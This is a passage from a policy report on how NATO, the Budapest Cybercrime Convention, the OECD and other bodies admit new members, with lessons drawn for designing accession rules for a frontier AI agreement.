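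Greece objected to North Macedonia's former name, Macedonia, because a region of Greece has the same name. In 1995 Greece promised not to oppose the country's entry into international organizations if it applied as "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia". Greece still blocked an invitation to join NATO in 2008. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2011, by 15 votes to 1, that Greece had broken its promise, but the country joined NATO only in 2020, after changing its name. It had been a candidate for EU membership since 2005, but Greece held up the start of talks for years. France blocked them in 2019 because it wanted to reform the admission process first, and Bulgaria blocked them in 2020 over a dispute about history and language. The talks formally opened in 2022, but to get further the country had to agree to mention its Bulgarian minority in its constitution.

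Sweden applied to NATO together with Finland in May 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Turkey complained that Sweden sheltered members of Kurdish groups that Turkey considers terrorist and restricted arms exports to Turkey. These complaints had at least some connection with a military alliance. But Turkey's president also linked the decision to buying F-16 fighter jets from the United States, which Sweden could do nothing about. Turkey ratified in January 2024, and the US government approved the sale within days. Hungary, which resented Swedish criticism of its democracy, ratified last, shortly after agreeing to buy four Swedish fighter jets. Sweden joined in March 2024, eleven months after Finland.

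Such delays become more likely as an organization grows. Suppose, for illustration, that each member independently has a 2% chance of having a serious enough quarrel with a given applicant to block it. With five members, the applicant has a 90% chance of meeting no veto. With 30, as NATO had when Sweden applied, the chance is 55%, and with 100 it is 13%. Real quarrels are not independent, since allies often share them, but each additional member with a veto can only make entry harder.

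### Limiting the veto

The obvious remedy is a qualified majority, which is more than half the votes but less than unanimity. If admission requires two thirds of 30 members, it takes 11 to refuse an applicant. The WTO's experience suggests that the rule must cover every step, including the decision to start a review and the choice of a chairperson. Any member should also be able to call a vote, so that no member regains a veto because the group habitually decides by consensus.

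If the United States and China founded an agreement alone, each could veto a third member even under a qualified-majority rule, because neither could reach the majority without the other. If each later brought in enough allies for its group to make up more than a third of the membership, both groups could still block new members. They might then admit states in pairs or batches, as the UN did in 1955. That would be slow, but it could be acceptable if neither group wanted the other to gain a majority.

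A time limit can keep members from stalling an application without openly refusing it. The treaty could treat an application as approved unless enough members object in writing within, say, six months. The 1961 Apostille Convention, on recognizing foreign public documents, gives members six months to object, but a newcomer still joins if one does, and the convention just doesn't apply between the two. Similarly, some GATT members approved Japan's membership in 1955 but for several years refused it the equal treatment that members normally gave one another.

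This would work well for exchanging incident reports, since a member could decline to send its most sensitive ones to a state it distrusts. Members could probably treat sales of advanced chips the same way. The arrangement would not work for a ceiling on training, because a newcomer that did not owe compliance to one member would in practice be exempt from the ceiling toward all of them.

A time limit is also little use if every national parliament must ratify each new member. NATO's leaders invited Sweden within six weeks of its application, and nearly all of the delay came afterwards, during ratification. An AI agreement could avoid this if its original treaty gave a council of members the power to admit new states. Parliaments would approve that power when they ratified the treaty.

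Drafters could also require each objector to give a reason connected with the agreement, and let an independent panel reject objections that lack one. But a state can usually find a relevant-sounding reason, as Turkey did, and Greece's case shows that a ruling may come too late to change anything. The treaty would have to say that the application goes ahead once the panel rejects the objection. Founders with serious security concerns may refuse to give up that much control over membership, but might accept the arrangement if they kept a veto over who receives their most sensitive information.

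## Admitting states by invitation, as the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime does

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime gives every party a veto over new members, yet 34 of its 82 parties joined by invitation. The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights and law organization separate from the EU, opened the convention for signature in November 2001. Parties must make hacking, computer fraud and similar acts crimes, and give their police powers to secure electronic evidence. They must also help one another investigate any crime with electronic evidence, such as a murder where the proof is in an email.

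### From a letter to full membership

Four countries outside the Council helped to negotiate the convention: Canada, Japan, South Africa and the United States. They could sign and ratify it as Council members could. All other states need an invitation under Article 37. The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime of 23 November 2001* (2022) describes the usual steps:

1. The state's foreign minister writes to the Council's Secretary General asking to accede.
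2. The secretariat consults all Council members, including any that have not joined the convention, and all the parties from outside the Council.
3. A group of government representatives examines the request and passes it to the Committee of Ministers, where every Council member has a seat. The committee can issue an invitation only if every party to the convention consents.
4. The invited state completes its own approval process and deposits its instrument of accession in Strasbourg.
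5. The convention takes effect for that state after three months, on the first day of the following month.

Before sending the letter, a state should have at least a draft law showing that it is likely to carry out the convention, according to the Council of Europe's *Joining the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). When it deposits its instrument, it must name the authorities that will handle extradition and requests for help. It must also make any reservations then, because it cannot add them later.

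Since April 2013, the Committee of Ministers has limited invitations to five years. This encourages governments to complete their accession and lets the parties reconsider if an invited state changes. The Council of Europe's *The Convention on Cybercrime (Budapest Convention, ETS No. 185) and its Protocols* shows that Burkina Faso and Niger once held invitations. Neither has joined, and both were off the list of invited states by June 2026.

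Each newcomer also gains a veto over the next applicant. If each of the 82 parties had an independent 2% chance of blocking an applicant, as in the earlier illustration, only 19% of applicants would get through. But the parties have agreed to invite at least 49 states. The lists do not show how many other states the parties turned down, or how many never asked because they expected a veto. The parties also have less reason to object than NATO members do, because Article 27 lets a party refuse a request for help if it thinks that helping would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. A party can therefore admit a state it distrusts and still decline to send it evidence.

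### Growth from 11 parties to 82

The table shows the number of new parties by region, based on the Council of Europe's *Milestones* and its more recent lists. Europe here means the Council's members, which include Turkey and the states of the South Caucasus.

| Period | Europe | Americas | Africa | Asia | Oceania | Total parties at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2001–2005 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
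| 2006–2010 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 2011–2015 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 47 |
| 2016–2021 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 66 |
| 2022–July 2026 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 5 | 82 |

For its first decade, the Budapest Convention had only one party from outside the Council of Europe, the United States. Ireland is now the only Council member that has not ratified it, so nearly all new parties will have to come from outside the Council. Asian states have been slow to join, and only four are parties.

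Another thirteen states, including Kenya, Malaysia, Mexico and South Korea, held invitations in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). The list gives expiry dates for the invitations but not when each state first asked, so it is hard to tell how long the whole process usually takes. Twelve of the invitations expire five years after they were issued, so the expiry dates show when those states were invited. Mexico's has no expiry date, presumably because it is older than the five-year limit introduced in 2013. By June 2026 the other twelve states had held their invitations for a median of about two years and nine months without joining.

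Other states have moved faster. In March 2024, 21 states held invitations, according to Digital Watch's *Tunisia becomes the 70th party to Convention on Cybercrime*. By June 2026, eight of them were still waiting to join, but most of the other thirteen had joined. Joining therefore seems to normally take two to four years from the invitation. The joining state spends much of that time passing laws and getting domestic approvals. Unlike in NATO, the existing members' parliaments do not have to ratify each new member.

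### How Brazil joined

According to EU Cyber Direct, a project on cyber diplomacy, Brazil at first declined to join, arguing that the treaty had a Western bias and that Brazil had taken no part in drafting it. Brazil later asked to accede, and the Council of Europe announced the invitation on 11 December 2019 (*Budapest Convention*, 2019).

Domestic approval took two years. Deputies and experts spoke in favor of accession at a congressional hearing in June 2021, The Rio Times reported, and Congress approved the treaty that December. In international law, Brazil acceded on 30 November 2022, almost three years after the invitation, according to the Council of Europe's *Notification of Accession* (2022). A law firm's notice, Demarest's *Brazil joins Convention on Cybercrime* (2022), had announced the accession before then. The convention took effect for Brazil on 1 March 2023, and the government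 published the decree enacting it domestically on 13 April, according to Digital Policy Alert.

Brazil's ministries said that joining the convention would give Brazilian authorities faster access to evidence held in other member countries, according to the public news agency, Agência Brasil (2022). Those members included many of the countries involved in most of Brazil's legal cooperation cases then under way. A treaty whose main benefit is help from other members becomes more attractive as more states join, and the same would probably be true of an exchange of AI incident reports.

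### Model laws, training and a seat in the room

Many states use the convention as a model for their own laws without belonging to it. By the end of 2025, 164 of the 193 UN members had used it as a guideline or source, up from 124 in 2013, according to the Council of Europe's *The global state of cybercrime legislation 2013* (2026). Over the same period, the number whose laws covered most of its offenses rose from 70 to 134, and the number whose laws provided most of its investigative powers rose from 50 to 104. The Council compiled these figures itself and warns that such laws may not fully meet the convention's terms. Still, a state that has copied the text has already made many of the legal changes needed to join.

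The Council also helps governments write the laws and trains the people who will use them. Its cybercrime office in Bucharest opened in 2014 and had 47 staff by the end of 2025. It ran 294 activities that year (Council of Europe, 2026). The office had already helped all four states that joined in 2025, particularly with legislation. Parties and invited states get priority for help beyond legislation, so a government that wants its investigators trained has a reason to apply.

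It is harder to tell how much the training contributed. By the end of 2025, 186 UN members, almost all of them, had taken part in the Council's cybercrime activities, so the new parties' participation is little evidence of its effect. Comparing how much help each state received, and when, would be more informative.

An invited state also becomes an observer on the Cybercrime Convention Committee, where the parties assess one another's laws, agree on how to interpret the treaty and prepare additions to it. The state becomes a full member of the committee once it accedes.

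Access to evidence is probably the strongest reason to join. Companies in a few countries hold much of the data that investigators elsewhere need, and requests under ordinary legal-assistance treaties are slow. Kovacs's *India and the Budapest Convention* cites a reported average response time of three years and four months. The convention's parties run a network of contact points that police can reach at any hour. The Council of Europe reports signs that companies cooperate more readily with authorities in states that have joined, though it gives no figures.

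A second protocol, open for signature since May 2022, would let investigators request some customer data directly from service providers abroad. By June 2026, 52 states had signed it but only four had ratified it, and it needs five ratifications to take effect. States may still have joined the convention in the hope of getting data faster.

The founders of an AI agreement could borrow much of this without deciding who may join. They could publish a model law on incident reporting and help other governments set up testing institutes. A state that used the law would be more useful to the members even if it never joined, and easier to admit if it later applied. A model law would do less for a training ban, because it would not remove a government's reason to keep training while its rivals stop.

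### Joining rules that others wrote

India has repeatedly objected that the drafters consulted few developing countries. It brought its law largely into line with the convention in 2008 but did not join. Kovacs doubts that the drafting process was the real obstacle, since in 2012 India ratified a tax convention it had not helped negotiate, and thinks the complaint reflects objections to the content. For example, the convention creates no terrorism offenses, though terrorism is one of India's main concerns, and Article 27 gives other parties grounds to refuse India's requests for assistance.

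India and Russia have also objected to Article 32(b). It lets investigators obtain data stored in another party's territory without that government's permission if a person with lawful authority to disclose the data consents. A Russian official argued that a service provider's consent would therefore be enough. The convention's committee has since issued guidance that service providers normally cannot give valid consent for their users. Kovacs points out that police in a hostile state could still say that the owner of a computer in India had agreed to a search, and they would not have to notify the Indian authorities.

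If India were a party, it could veto an invitation to such a state. As a non-party, it has no vote, and a rival that joined first could block India's own invitation. But Kovacs also asks how useful a cybercrime treaty can be if Russia and China never join. Members can use the veto to keep out hostile states, but those may be the states whose cooperation they need most.

Russia belonged to the Council of Europe from 1996 to 2022 and took part in preparing the convention, but never signed it. Alexander Seger, a former executive secretary of the convention's committee, argues in Just Security that Russia misread Article 32 and that its real reasons for staying out were that it wanted governments to control the information that reaches their citizens and had little interest in effective cooperation against cybercrime. Seger spent years promoting the convention and is not a neutral judge, but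 Russia's later proposals support his claim about controlling information.

The convention's supporters reply that states joining later have the same status as founders. A state that did not negotiate the original text can help interpret it and write new protocols. That is a substantial offer, but it leaves in place the provisions India dislikes. The Council of Europe overstates the case when it tells governments that joining has "no disadvantages".

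### The United Nations convention

Russia lobbied for a UN treaty on cybercrime in 2010 and failed. It tried again in the General Assembly in 2019, with seventeen co-sponsors including China, Iran and North Korea, according to The Cipher Brief. The assembly agreed to start negotiations, though more states voted against or abstained than voted in favor, according to the Lowy Institute. India voted for the resolution and Brazil abstained.

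Talks began in early 2022, and the General Assembly adopted the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime on 24 December 2024. Most of Russia's proposals failed, and the main provisions on offenses, investigative powers and cooperation closely follow the Budapest Convention. As a compromise, the assembly agreed to negotiate a protocol that could add offenses. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, expects Russia to use a UN meeting in January 2027 to push for more control over information.

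The UN convention opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025, and 72 countries signed, according to CADE's *UN Convention against Cybercrime opens for signature in Hanoi*. By early December 2026 it had 96 signatories, including Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom but not the United States. Indonesia signed on 24 September 2026 and India a day later. Agusman and Rosandry (2026), in *Indonesia can't afford to sit out the first cybercrime treaty*, urged Indonesia to ratify the text it had helped write.

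Ratification has been much slower. The treaty needs 40 ratifications and had three by early December, from Qatar in February 2026 and from Azerbaijan and Vietnam in April. All three countries rejected the clause that would let other parties take them to the International Court of Justice, according to *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. Qatar also excluded three articles that it said conflicted with Islamic law and its own laws and values. Russia planned to send the treaty to its parliament by the end of 2026, also with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion,’*.

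The signatories have also not settled how their future meetings will work. According to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026), they failed to agree on the role of civil society groups in January 2026, and the question was still open in November. The treaty may still succeed despite its slow start. The Budapest Convention took more than two and a half years to enter into force, even though it needed only five ratifications.

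### Did exclusion produce the rival?

Russia had a seat at the Budapest negotiations, so exclusion doesn't explain why it proposed a UN treaty, but exclusion may explain why enough states voted for the proposal. Seger (2025), in *The ‘Hanoi Convention’ against cybercrime*, says that states could not agree on a UN treaty for more than thirty years, mainly because most democracies thought it would endanger human rights and a free internet. Until Russia's resolution passed, a developing country that wanted to help write global rules on cybercrime therefore had few places to do so.

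If exclusion from the Budapest Convention affected the votes, states with no route into it should have supported the resolution more than states with invitations, even among countries equally close to Russia. Brazil and India fit this pattern, since Brazil had already decided to join the convention when it abstained. But two countries are weak evidence, and India also had closer ties with Russia. An analysis in Lawfare gives another possible reason for the votes. It argues that developing countries support such proposals because they gain too little from the internet economy and bear too much of the cost of cybercrime.

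Russia failed to win enough support for a rival treaty in 2010, when the Budapest Convention had only one party from outside Europe, and succeeded in 2019, when the Convention had about 65 parties on several continents. This timing does not fit well with the idea that states backed a rival mainly because the Convention's membership was narrow. If they had, support should have fallen as membership grew.

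The signatures that followed are more suggestive. By late September 2026, 44 of the UN convention's signatories had no formal link to the Budapest Convention, although the two treaties share much of their content. These states may have cared about having helped to write the UN text. But they may also have preferred it because it has no counterpart to Budapest's Article 32(b), or because any state can join without the other parties' consent. Signing commits a state to little, so ratifications will be better evidence. There are three so far, and only two of them, Qatar's and Vietnam's, come from states outside the Budapest Convention.

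On this evidence, exclusion probably helped Russia gather support for the UN treaty, which it wanted for other reasons. The UN treaty has not visibly hurt the Budapest Convention. Thirteen states from outside Europe joined the convention in the six years from 2016 to 2021, and sixteen in the four and a half years after that. The Council of Europe credits both the UN treaty and its own second protocol with raising interest. Their effects are hard to separate because the UN talks began in the same year that the protocol opened for signature.

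Of the Budapest Convention's 82 parties, 43, including Brazil, have also signed the UN convention. States could likewise belong both to China's AI organization and to an agreement founded by others, at least if that agreement covered incident reports or joint testing. A rival to a training ban would be more dangerous, because if it permitted training runs above the ban's ceiling, a state could join it, exceed the ceiling, and still claim to be following international rules.

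## Reviewing applicants before admission, as the OECD does

A state needs little more than a draft law before it can ask for an invitation to join the Budapest Convention. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich democracies that compares policies and sets economic standards, demands far more. It reviews each applicant's laws and practice before members decide whether to admit it. This accession review is a form of conditionality, meaning that members make a benefit, here membership, depend on reforms.

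### From opening talks to the final vote

The OECD's Council, where every member has a seat, first decides whether to open talks with a country. It considers whether the country is like-minded and a "significant player", whether membership would benefit both sides, and "global considerations". These criteria leave the members almost complete discretion. According to SeeNews' *OECD to open accession talks with Bulgaria, Croatia, Romania*, Bulgaria first expressed interest in 1992. It waited thirty years for talks to open.

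The Council then adopts a roadmap, which lists the committees that will review the country and the principles they will apply. Indonesia's roadmap names 26 committees, covering subjects from bribery and taxation to fisheries and shipbuilding (OECD, 2024). The applicant responds with an initial memorandum comparing its laws and practice with each of the about 270 OECD legal instruments that apply to all members. Many of these are non-binding recommendations, including the OECD's AI Principles. Where the applicant falls short, it proposes changes and a timetable.

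OECD staff gather information and write a background report for each committee. The committees consist mainly of officials from member governments. They question the applicant, often over several rounds, and also meet without it. Each committee decides which reforms the applicant must adopt before the review can end and which can wait until after entry. Even one committee's review can be a lot of work. Romania's tax review involved ten evaluations by subsidiary groups, according to businessforum.ro's *Romania passes key OECD tax evaluation milestone* (2026).

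When a committee is satisfied with the applicant, it adopts a formal opinion. The Council receives all the opinions together, so one unfinished review delays the rest. The applicant also submits a final statement accepting the obligations of membership. The Council must then agree unanimously to invite the applicant to join. If invited, the country ratifies an accession agreement and becomes a member when it deposits its instrument of accession with the French government.

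Applicants can attend most committee meetings throughout the process, but they have no part in decisions. They also pay for the review, in advance.

In the OECD's *Resolution of the Council on the Opening of Accession Discussions* (2022), the Council told six new candidates to meet the requirements within "a reasonable time" but set no deadline. It also said it could stop any candidate's process by consensus. A single member can therefore keep an applicant out indefinitely but cannot formally end the application.

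### Costa Rica's six years

The OECD Council opened talks with Costa Rica on 9 April 2015 and adopted a roadmap for its accession three months later, according to the OECD's *Accession to the Organisation*. Costa Rica had to state its position on 260 legal instruments, The Tico Times (2015) reported, and 22 committees then reviewed the country. The review took five years, and the Council invited Costa Rica to join on 15 May 2020. Ratification took another year, and Costa Rica became a member on 25 May 2021.

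Costa Rica made many of its main reforms near the end of the review. In 2019 it passed a law making companies, and not only individuals, liable for bribing foreign officials, as the anti-bribery reviewers had wanted. That year it also gave its competition authorities more independence and stronger powers, and strengthened the legal position of its statistics office. In February 2020, three months before the OECD invited it to join, it created a deposit insurance fund to protect bank customers.

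This timing suggests the prospect of a vote helped get the laws through parliament. It also meant the Council voted before anyone could know how well Costa Rica would apply them.

### Russia and the current candidates

The Council opened talks with Russia in May 2007, together with Chile, Estonia, Israel and Slovenia. The other four joined in 2010. Russia joined the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention in 2012 as part of its effort to qualify, but it was still under review in March 2014, when the OECD suspended the process during Russia's annexation of Crimea. The reasons for the suspension were unrelated to what the technical committees were examining. The Council ended the process in February 2022, a day after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

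Eight countries were candidates in early December 2026:

| Candidate | Talks opened | Time since then | Reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Romania | January 2022 | 4 years 10 months | 24 of 25 committees finished |
| Croatia | January 2022 | 4 years 10 months | 21 of 25 finished |
| Bulgaria | January 2022 | 4 years 10 months | 18 of 25 finished by May 2026 |
| Argentina | January 2022 | 4 years 10 months | Under way; roadmap adopted only in March 2024 |
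| Brazil and Peru | January 2022 | 4 years 10 months | Not finished |
| Indonesia | February 2024 | 2 years 9 months | Under way |
| Thailand | June 2024 | 2 years 5 months | Under way |

Some of these reviews are far from finished. OECD experts were examining Argentina's statistics system in November 2026, according to Perfil's *El INDEC recibió a una misión de la OCDE* (2026). Indonesia is preparing for a Trade Committee meeting in April 2027, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Indonesia Advances OECD Accession to Boost National Competitiveness* (2026).

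Romania received the 24th of the 25 favorable opinions it needs to join the OECD on 2 April 2026, according to Dumitrescu's *Romania receives 24th favorable opinion out of 25 needed to join OECD*. Eight months later it was still waiting for the Trade Committee's opinion, its prime minister said in AGERPRES's *PM Niculescu* (2026). Bulgaria's ambassador to the EU said on 30 November that the committee was waiting for American consent to all three candidates from the EU, according to Večernji list's *SAD blokira ulazak Hrvatske u OECD, iza svega stoji Trump*.

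Croatia has faced the same problem since March 2025, when the trade committee postponed its vote on the country. Oslobođenje's *Nova odluka Washingtona, SAD blokirale ulazak Hrvatske u OECD* (2026) attributes the American position to the trade dispute between the United States and the EU. The Croatian government gives the same explanation in tportal's *Amerikanci blokiraju ulazak Hrvatske u OECD* (2026). The government also says Croatia has met every technical criterion, though three other committees have yet to finish their reviews. Romania is the clearer case of a political block, since nothing else stands in the way of its accession.

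The United States also raised trade complaints during Colombia's review, including over truck imports and medicines. Colombia could change its own rules, but Romania, Croatia and Bulgaria cannot settle this dispute themselves because the EU conducts trade policy for its members. Indonesia's roadmap says that bilateral issues "should not be an impediment" to accession, but this has little effect when the opinion needs every member's consent.

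### How much reform does a review cause?

There is little independent evidence on how much reform the OECD's reviews bring about. The OECD describes them as "a powerful catalyst for reform", but it has an obvious interest in saying so.

The closest research concerns trade. The economists Man-Keung Tang and Shang-Jin Wei found in 2009 that joining the GATT or the WTO tended to raise a country's income, but only if the country had gone through a rigorous accession process. The commitments countries made when joining helped most where governance was poor. This fits the idea that demanding conditions produce useful reforms. However, income is an indirect measure of reform, and governments willing to accept a hard negotiation may already have been more committed to reform. Tang and Wei tried to allow for this, but doing so completely is difficult.

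This problem is worse for the OECD because the Council chooses candidates partly for the progress they have already made, so comparing them with countries that never became candidates would exaggerate the effect of the review. A more informative approach is to check, for each law, whether the government had already promised it, whether anyone else was demanding it, and whether the same bill had previously failed.

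Costa Rica's largest reform of the period, a tax and spending law passed in December 2018, probably did not result from the review. The budget deficit was about 6% of GDP, and the government needed money whether or not the country joined the OECD. The review more likely led to the law on corporate bribery, since the Anti-Bribery Convention required it and few Costa Rican voters were demanding it.

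In Bulgaria, too, the review's effect is clearer for some reforms than for others. In May 2026 the country still had to pass laws on state-owned companies, waste, investment and corruption, according to Economic.bg's *Bulgaria is nearing the end of the technical phase of its* (2026). One amendment would give OECD countries outside the EU equal treatment when Bulgaria screens foreign investment. Bulgaria would probably not be making this change now without the review. But the EU had been pressing Bulgaria over corruption and its courts for many years, so the OECD deserves at most part of the credit for reforms in those areas.

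Once a state has joined, the existing members have less to offer it in return for reform. The OECD now makes new members agree to submit progress reports and to pay for their evaluation. This should reveal some broken promises, but the OECD can no longer withhold membership until they are kept. The EU has faced the same problem with members that undid reforms after joining.

### How a review can fail

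A country can pass a law to satisfy the reviewers and never enforce it. Many parties to the Anti-Bribery Convention, including some longstanding OECD members, have the required laws but have never punished anyone for bribing a foreign official. Signs of weak enforcement include a lack of cases, or an agency without the staff and budget to bring them. Reviewers can check the budget before admission, but if the law was passed in the last year of the review, they have almost no enforcement record to check.

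Committees may also soften their findings because their governments want the applicant to join. One sign is a favorable opinion when the problems in the background report remain unsolved. Another is that, late in the process, a committee lets the country postpone an essential reform until after it joins. Outsiders will often struggle to notice either, because the OECD can publish the background reports but shares the final evaluations only with the Council. This secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether a committee is withholding its approval for technical or political reasons.

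A review can also last so long that the applicant loses interest. Brazil submitted its initial memorandum in 2022 under President Jair Bolsonaro, who had made membership a priority. His successor, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, was much less keen. A change of government can also increase interest. Argentina received its roadmap only after Javier Milei, who wanted to join, became president in December 2023. Slow answers to committees, bills that lapse at an election and an empty post for the official in charge of accession suggest that interest is fading.

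An applicant must also assess itself against any instrument that the OECD adopts after the initial memorandum. This requirement is reasonable, but if the standards keep changing during a long review, the applicant may have more to do each year.

### What a frontier AI agreement could use

An AI agreement could borrow the OECD's self-assessment, its parallel reviews and its practice of telling applicants early which reforms are essential. It would need fewer than the OECD's 26 committees, and three teams might be enough: one for domestic law, one for chips and data centers, and one for the applicant's ability to protect shared information. Independent specialists should write the findings before member governments vote on them. A government could still vote against a qualified applicant for political reasons, but it could not claim that the applicant had failed the technical review.

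The OECD's timetable would be a serious problem. Scher and colleagues expect a joint US-Chinese halt to hold for a couple of years, and Costa Rica's review alone took more than twice that long.

The limits would also change during the review. If members lower the ceiling on training computation, an applicant that has just written the old number into law would have to go back to its parliament. Reviewers should therefore care more about whether the applicant's regulator can adopt a new limit within, say, thirty days than about whether its current law contains the right number.

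A review with a fixed deadline might run as follows. The periods are illustrative:

| Time | Step |
| --- | --- |
| Application | The state submits a self-assessment on a standard form and declares its large data centers |
| End of month 1 | Reviewers return an incomplete application, or accept it and fix the list of conditions |
| Months 2–5 | The three teams work at the same time |
| Month 6 | The teams publish their findings, leaving out sensitive details, and members vote on provisional entry |
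| Months 7–18 | The state is a provisional member, and reviewers check how it applies the rules |
| End of month 18 | Members vote on full membership |

If the findings are favorable and the members fail to vote on time, the applicant should move to the next stage automatically. If the findings are unfavorable, the application should end, and the state could apply again once it has fixed the problems. If a missed deadline advanced applicants regardless of the findings, a state could withhold information and wait for the deadline to pass.

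A provisional member would accept the training limit and admit inspectors from the first day, even if it still had laws to pass. In return, it could receive routine incident reports and small batches of chips for use in monitored facilities. It would not yet vote on new rules or see the most sensitive reports. Those reports would be withheld because members can stop sending chips if the state cheats, but cannot take back information it has already seen.

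The year of provisional membership would address the weakness in Costa Rica's timetable, which left several laws too new to judge. Reviewers could make unannounced visits and see whether the regulator reports a simulated incident on time. Detecting hidden training would be technically harder, and if reviewers could not do it, the state should not become a full member, however good its laws are.

A deadline puts pressure on reviewers to approve a weak applicant. To limit this, the members could allow one extension of six months, after which the applicant must qualify or leave. The members should also pay for the review themselves. Charging applicants makes some sense when states are eager to join, as at the OECD, but not when the members are trying to recruit capable states.

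## Using observer and partner status before full membership

Many organizations offer observer or partner status to states that, unlike the provisional members described above, have not passed a review. They do this either to prepare those states for entry or to work with them while they stay outside.

The rights, duties and support that come with the status vary a lot. BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that began with Brazil, Russia, India and China, lets its partners attend parts of its summits and endorse its statements, but gives them no say in decisions. NATO's Membership Action Plan gives participants more support and requires more of them. According to NATO's *Membership Action Plan (MAP)*, each participant submits a yearly program of political, economic, military and legal preparations. NATO's experts advise it during the year, and all the members meet it annually to assess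 its progress. The European Union also provides money, and set aside about €14 billion for 2021–27 to help Turkey and the western Balkans prepare for membership.

A non-member can also take on heavy obligations. Turkey has been in a customs union with the EU since the end of 1995, so it must apply the tariffs the EU sets on industrial goods from other countries, even though it has no vote on them.

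Organizations are careful about promising entry. NATO says that taking part in its Membership Action Plan "does not prejudge any decision" on membership. But when Montenegro entered the plan, NATO's secretary general called the invitation a "stepping stone" to full membership (NATO 2009). In 1999 the EU declared Turkey "destined to join" but gave no date.

### How many states moved up

| Status | States that entered it | Became members | Time from status to membership |
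| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NATO Membership Action Plan, since 1999 | 12 | 11 | About 5 years for seven states, 7 to 10 for three, almost 21 for North Macedonia |
| EU candidate, since December 1999 | 23 | 13 | About 4½ years for ten states, 7 for two, 9 for Croatia |
| Observer at the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), since 1976 | 7 | 6 | 1 to 5 years |
| BRICS partner, to the end of 2025 | 10 | 0 | None has joined |

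The table counts EU waits from the summit that confirmed thirteen candidates at once. Most of them had already been in the accession process for two years, so the table understates their wait. It also makes every process look faster than it is because it includes only states that were admitted, which leaves out Turkey, an EU candidate for 27 years.

The EU total combines two very different periods. Of the fourteen states that were candidates by the end of 2004, all but Turkey have joined, while none of the nine later candidates has. Four of the nine became candidates only in 2022 or 2023, so it is too early to call them failures, and Iceland gave up its bid in 2015. But North Macedonia has been a candidate since 2005, Montenegro since 2010 and Serbia since 2012. Candidate status was much the same in both periods, but the later candidates had more disputes with their neighbors and weaker institutions,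 and the members had become less eager to admit anyone.

NATO's record looks better partly because it gave the plan mainly to states it already expected to admit. It denied Georgia and Ukraine the plan in 2008, and counting those two would lower the rate from 11 of 12 to 11 of 14. An older and looser program, the Partnership for Peace, was open to almost any European or former Soviet state. Of the 34 states that have joined it since 1994, 16 are now in NATO. The others include Russia, as well as Austria, Ireland and Switzerland, which have never applied to join NATO.

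As of December 2025, Bosnia and Herzegovina was the only state still in NATO's Membership Action Plan, which it was invited to join in 2010. Bosnia had to register military property as belonging to the state before NATO would accept its first yearly program. NATO members dropped that precondition in 2018 but still consider the registration essential.

Finland and Sweden joined NATO without taking part in the plan. Finland joined in April 2023, less than eleven months after applying. Both countries had worked with NATO since 1994, and their armed forces could already operate alongside members' forces. Finland's case suggests that preparation matters more than formal status, at least when the members badly want the applicant.

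Timor-Leste applied to join ASEAN in 2011 and waited more than eleven years for an answer, because some members doubted that it had enough trained officials to take part. In November 2022 the members agreed in principle to admit it and let it observe all their meetings. The following May they adopted a roadmap listing what Timor-Leste still had to do, and it joined in October 2025. Papua New Guinea has been an observer since 1976 without joining, and ASEAN's charter restricts membership to states in the recognized region of Southeast Asia. ASEAN also has "dialogue partners" such as China and the United States, which hold regular summits with it but, as everyone understands, have no prospect of membership.

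The BRICS figure is weak evidence so far, because the partner category dates only from October 2024. Indonesia was on an early list of partners and became a full member in January 2025, but the leaders had approved its membership in 2023, before the category existed. Turkey wanted to join BRICS, which offered it partner status instead. Turkey had not publicly accepted the offer by the end of 2025. A government that wants membership may see partner status as a polite refusal.

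These counts show that the same preparatory status can lead to membership in one decade and not in the next. We cannot tell from them whether the status makes entry more likely, because members grant it to states they are already considering for membership.

### Promising membership to Georgia and Ukraine

The danger of promising too much became clear after NATO's Bucharest summit in April 2008. The United States wanted to give Georgia and Ukraine the Membership Action Plan, but Germany and France objected. As a compromise, the members withheld the plan but declared that the two countries "will become members of NATO". They set no date and offered no protection in the meantime, since NATO's promise of mutual defense covers only members.

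Russia and Georgia were at war four months later. That December, NATO asked Georgia and Ukraine to write yearly reform programs, much as participants in the plan do, so the two countries took on the work without participant status. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Neither Georgia nor Ukraine has joined NATO.

The political scientist John Mearsheimer argues that the promise itself provoked Russia, which saw a NATO presence in Ukraine as a threat to its security. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, instead blamed the German and French leaders of 2008, saying in 2022 that their miscalculation had left his country in a gray zone between NATO and Russia. Angela Merkel, Germany's chancellor in 2008, replied that the plan would not have protected Ukraine, because preparing for membership takes years and Russia would not have waited.

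Others doubt that the summit mattered much. Ukraine had declared itself non-aligned in 2010 and was still formally non-aligned when Russia took Crimea. The crisis that led to the annexation began over a trade and political agreement with the EU. Finland's entry more than doubled NATO's land border with Russia, and Russia did not attack. These facts weigh against the view that Russia responds mainly to NATO's expansion. Mearsheimer could answer that Ukraine matters far more to Russia than Finland does, and that Ukraine's military ties with NATO continued while it was non-aligned.

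Merkel seems right about the plan. It contained no defense guarantee, so granting it would have left both countries exposed for years, and Russia might have taken it as a stronger provocation than the summit's vague promise. But neither Mearsheimer's view nor Zelensky's supports the compromise, which announced future membership and left the applicants unprotected until then. Mearsheimer's view implies that the members should have promised nothing, and Zelensky's implies that they should have offered protection.

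Finland and Sweden got better treatment. A week before they applied, Britain signed a declaration with each, under which either side would help the other if attacked. The declarations were political and had less force than a treaty, but they covered the period in which an applicant is most exposed.

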